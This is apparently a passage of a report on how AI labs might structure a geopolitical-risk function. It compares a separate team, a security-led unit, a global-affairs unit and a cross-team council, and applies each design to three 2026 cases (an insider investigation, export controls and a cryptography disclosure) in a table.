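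Most companies would put the unit under global affairs. There, it would hear early about changes in political opinion in Washington and could draw on existing contacts. But it would also inherit that department's bias towards reassurance, and might learn too late what engineers can and cannot do.

A cross-team council would bring together people from security, AI safety, global affairs, legal and engineering when a problem arose. Rio Tinto now works this way, with task forces of around ten people for particular issues. When the US introduced tariffs in 2025, the company had scenarios ready and could start adjusting its supply chains at once. A council costs little and makes specialists talk to each other, but its members have other jobs, so there may be nobody thinking about the problem between meetings.

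KPMG's *The CEO as Chief Geopolitical Officer* (2018) would have the chief executive take on the role personally instead of creating a new post. Chief executives do make the big decisions, as Amodei's meeting with Pete Hegseth showed, but they have no time to prepare by rehearsing a dozen unpleasant scenarios.

### Three cases from 2026

Nobody has published a test of these designs at a lab. The table is original analysis that applies them to the Alfozan case, the June export controls and the cryptography disclosure. "Security chief" means an executive in charge of both cyber and physical security.

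| Case | Design | Who would notice | Who would decide | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | Separate team | Security staff; the team could explain Saudi interests | Security chief, with lawyers | Signs that security staff didn't pass on |
| Alfozan | Under security chief | The unit, from logs, cameras and knowledge of the country | Security chief, with lawyers | Effects on the lab's talks with Saudi officials |
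| Alfozan | Under global affairs | Security staff; global affairs would know about the talks | Security chief, with lawyers | The link between the talks and one employee's searches |
| Alfozan | Council | Whichever member raised the case | Security chief, after consulting a few members | Signs that appeared between meetings |
| Export controls | Separate team | The team, if it was watching both Amazon and the White House | Chief executive, on the team's advice | How serious the vulnerability was |
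| Export controls | Under security chief | Safeguards staff, if the researchers told the lab first | Chief executive, on the security chief's advice | The politics behind the order |
| Export controls | Under global affairs | Global affairs, through officials | Chief executive, on global affairs' advice | How hard it is to block users by nationality |
| Export controls | Council | Safeguards staff or global affairs | Chief executive, after hearing both | Little, if a plan existed; otherwise precious hours |
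| Cryptography | Separate team | Researchers | Chief executive, on the team's advice | Technical details that change the urgency |
| Cryptography | Under security chief | Researchers | Chief executive, on the security chief's advice | How foreign customers and governments would react |
| Cryptography | Under global affairs | Researchers | Chief executive, on global affairs' advice | The danger of telling too many contacts |
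| Cryptography | Council | Researchers | Chief executive, after hearing several views | A leak from its own enlarged circle |

The design makes little difference to who decides. The chief executive would settle both disputes involving the US government, and security staff and lawyers would handle a suspected employee. A new team usually wouldn't have been the first to notice a problem either, since researchers found the weaknesses in cryptography and OpenAI's staff found the recorder. These cases don't support creating a large department with its own investigators.

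The labs could have used somebody to connect facts and prepare in advance. In the Alfozan case, a person who knew which talks with Saudi Arabia were sensitive might have seen more in a search for executives' travel plans than a log analyst would. This is speculative because the signs were ambiguous, and the same knowledge could also have cast suspicion on innocent colleagues.

The export controls are a better argument for planning. If Anthropic had already been able to separate users by nationality, it might have kept both models running for Americans. But it would have had to ask a great many customers for proof of citizenship, and some would have refused. A planner could at least have put that choice to executives in the spring, when they had time to think about it.

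The cryptography disclosure shows why a full council should not handle everything. Each person who knows about an unpublished weakness could leak it, so three or four people may have to decide whom to tell. One of them should be able to predict how customers in Europe or Asia will react when they learn that the US government was told first.

The best fit is probably a council with a small permanent staff, independent of both security and global affairs. The staff would write the plans, keep the record of government requests, and be able to summon the right people at any hour. For comparison, EDF, the French energy company, has a former diplomat, one deputy and a network of correspondents whose work adds up to five to ten full-time jobs. The head of the staff would report to the chief executive and have the right to go to the board's safety committee without permission.

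A lab could test the idea before appointing anyone to the role. It could run the June order as an exercise on a Friday afternoon and time how long staff took to find out which users and employees the order covered, whether the vulnerability was real, and who should call the Commerce Department.
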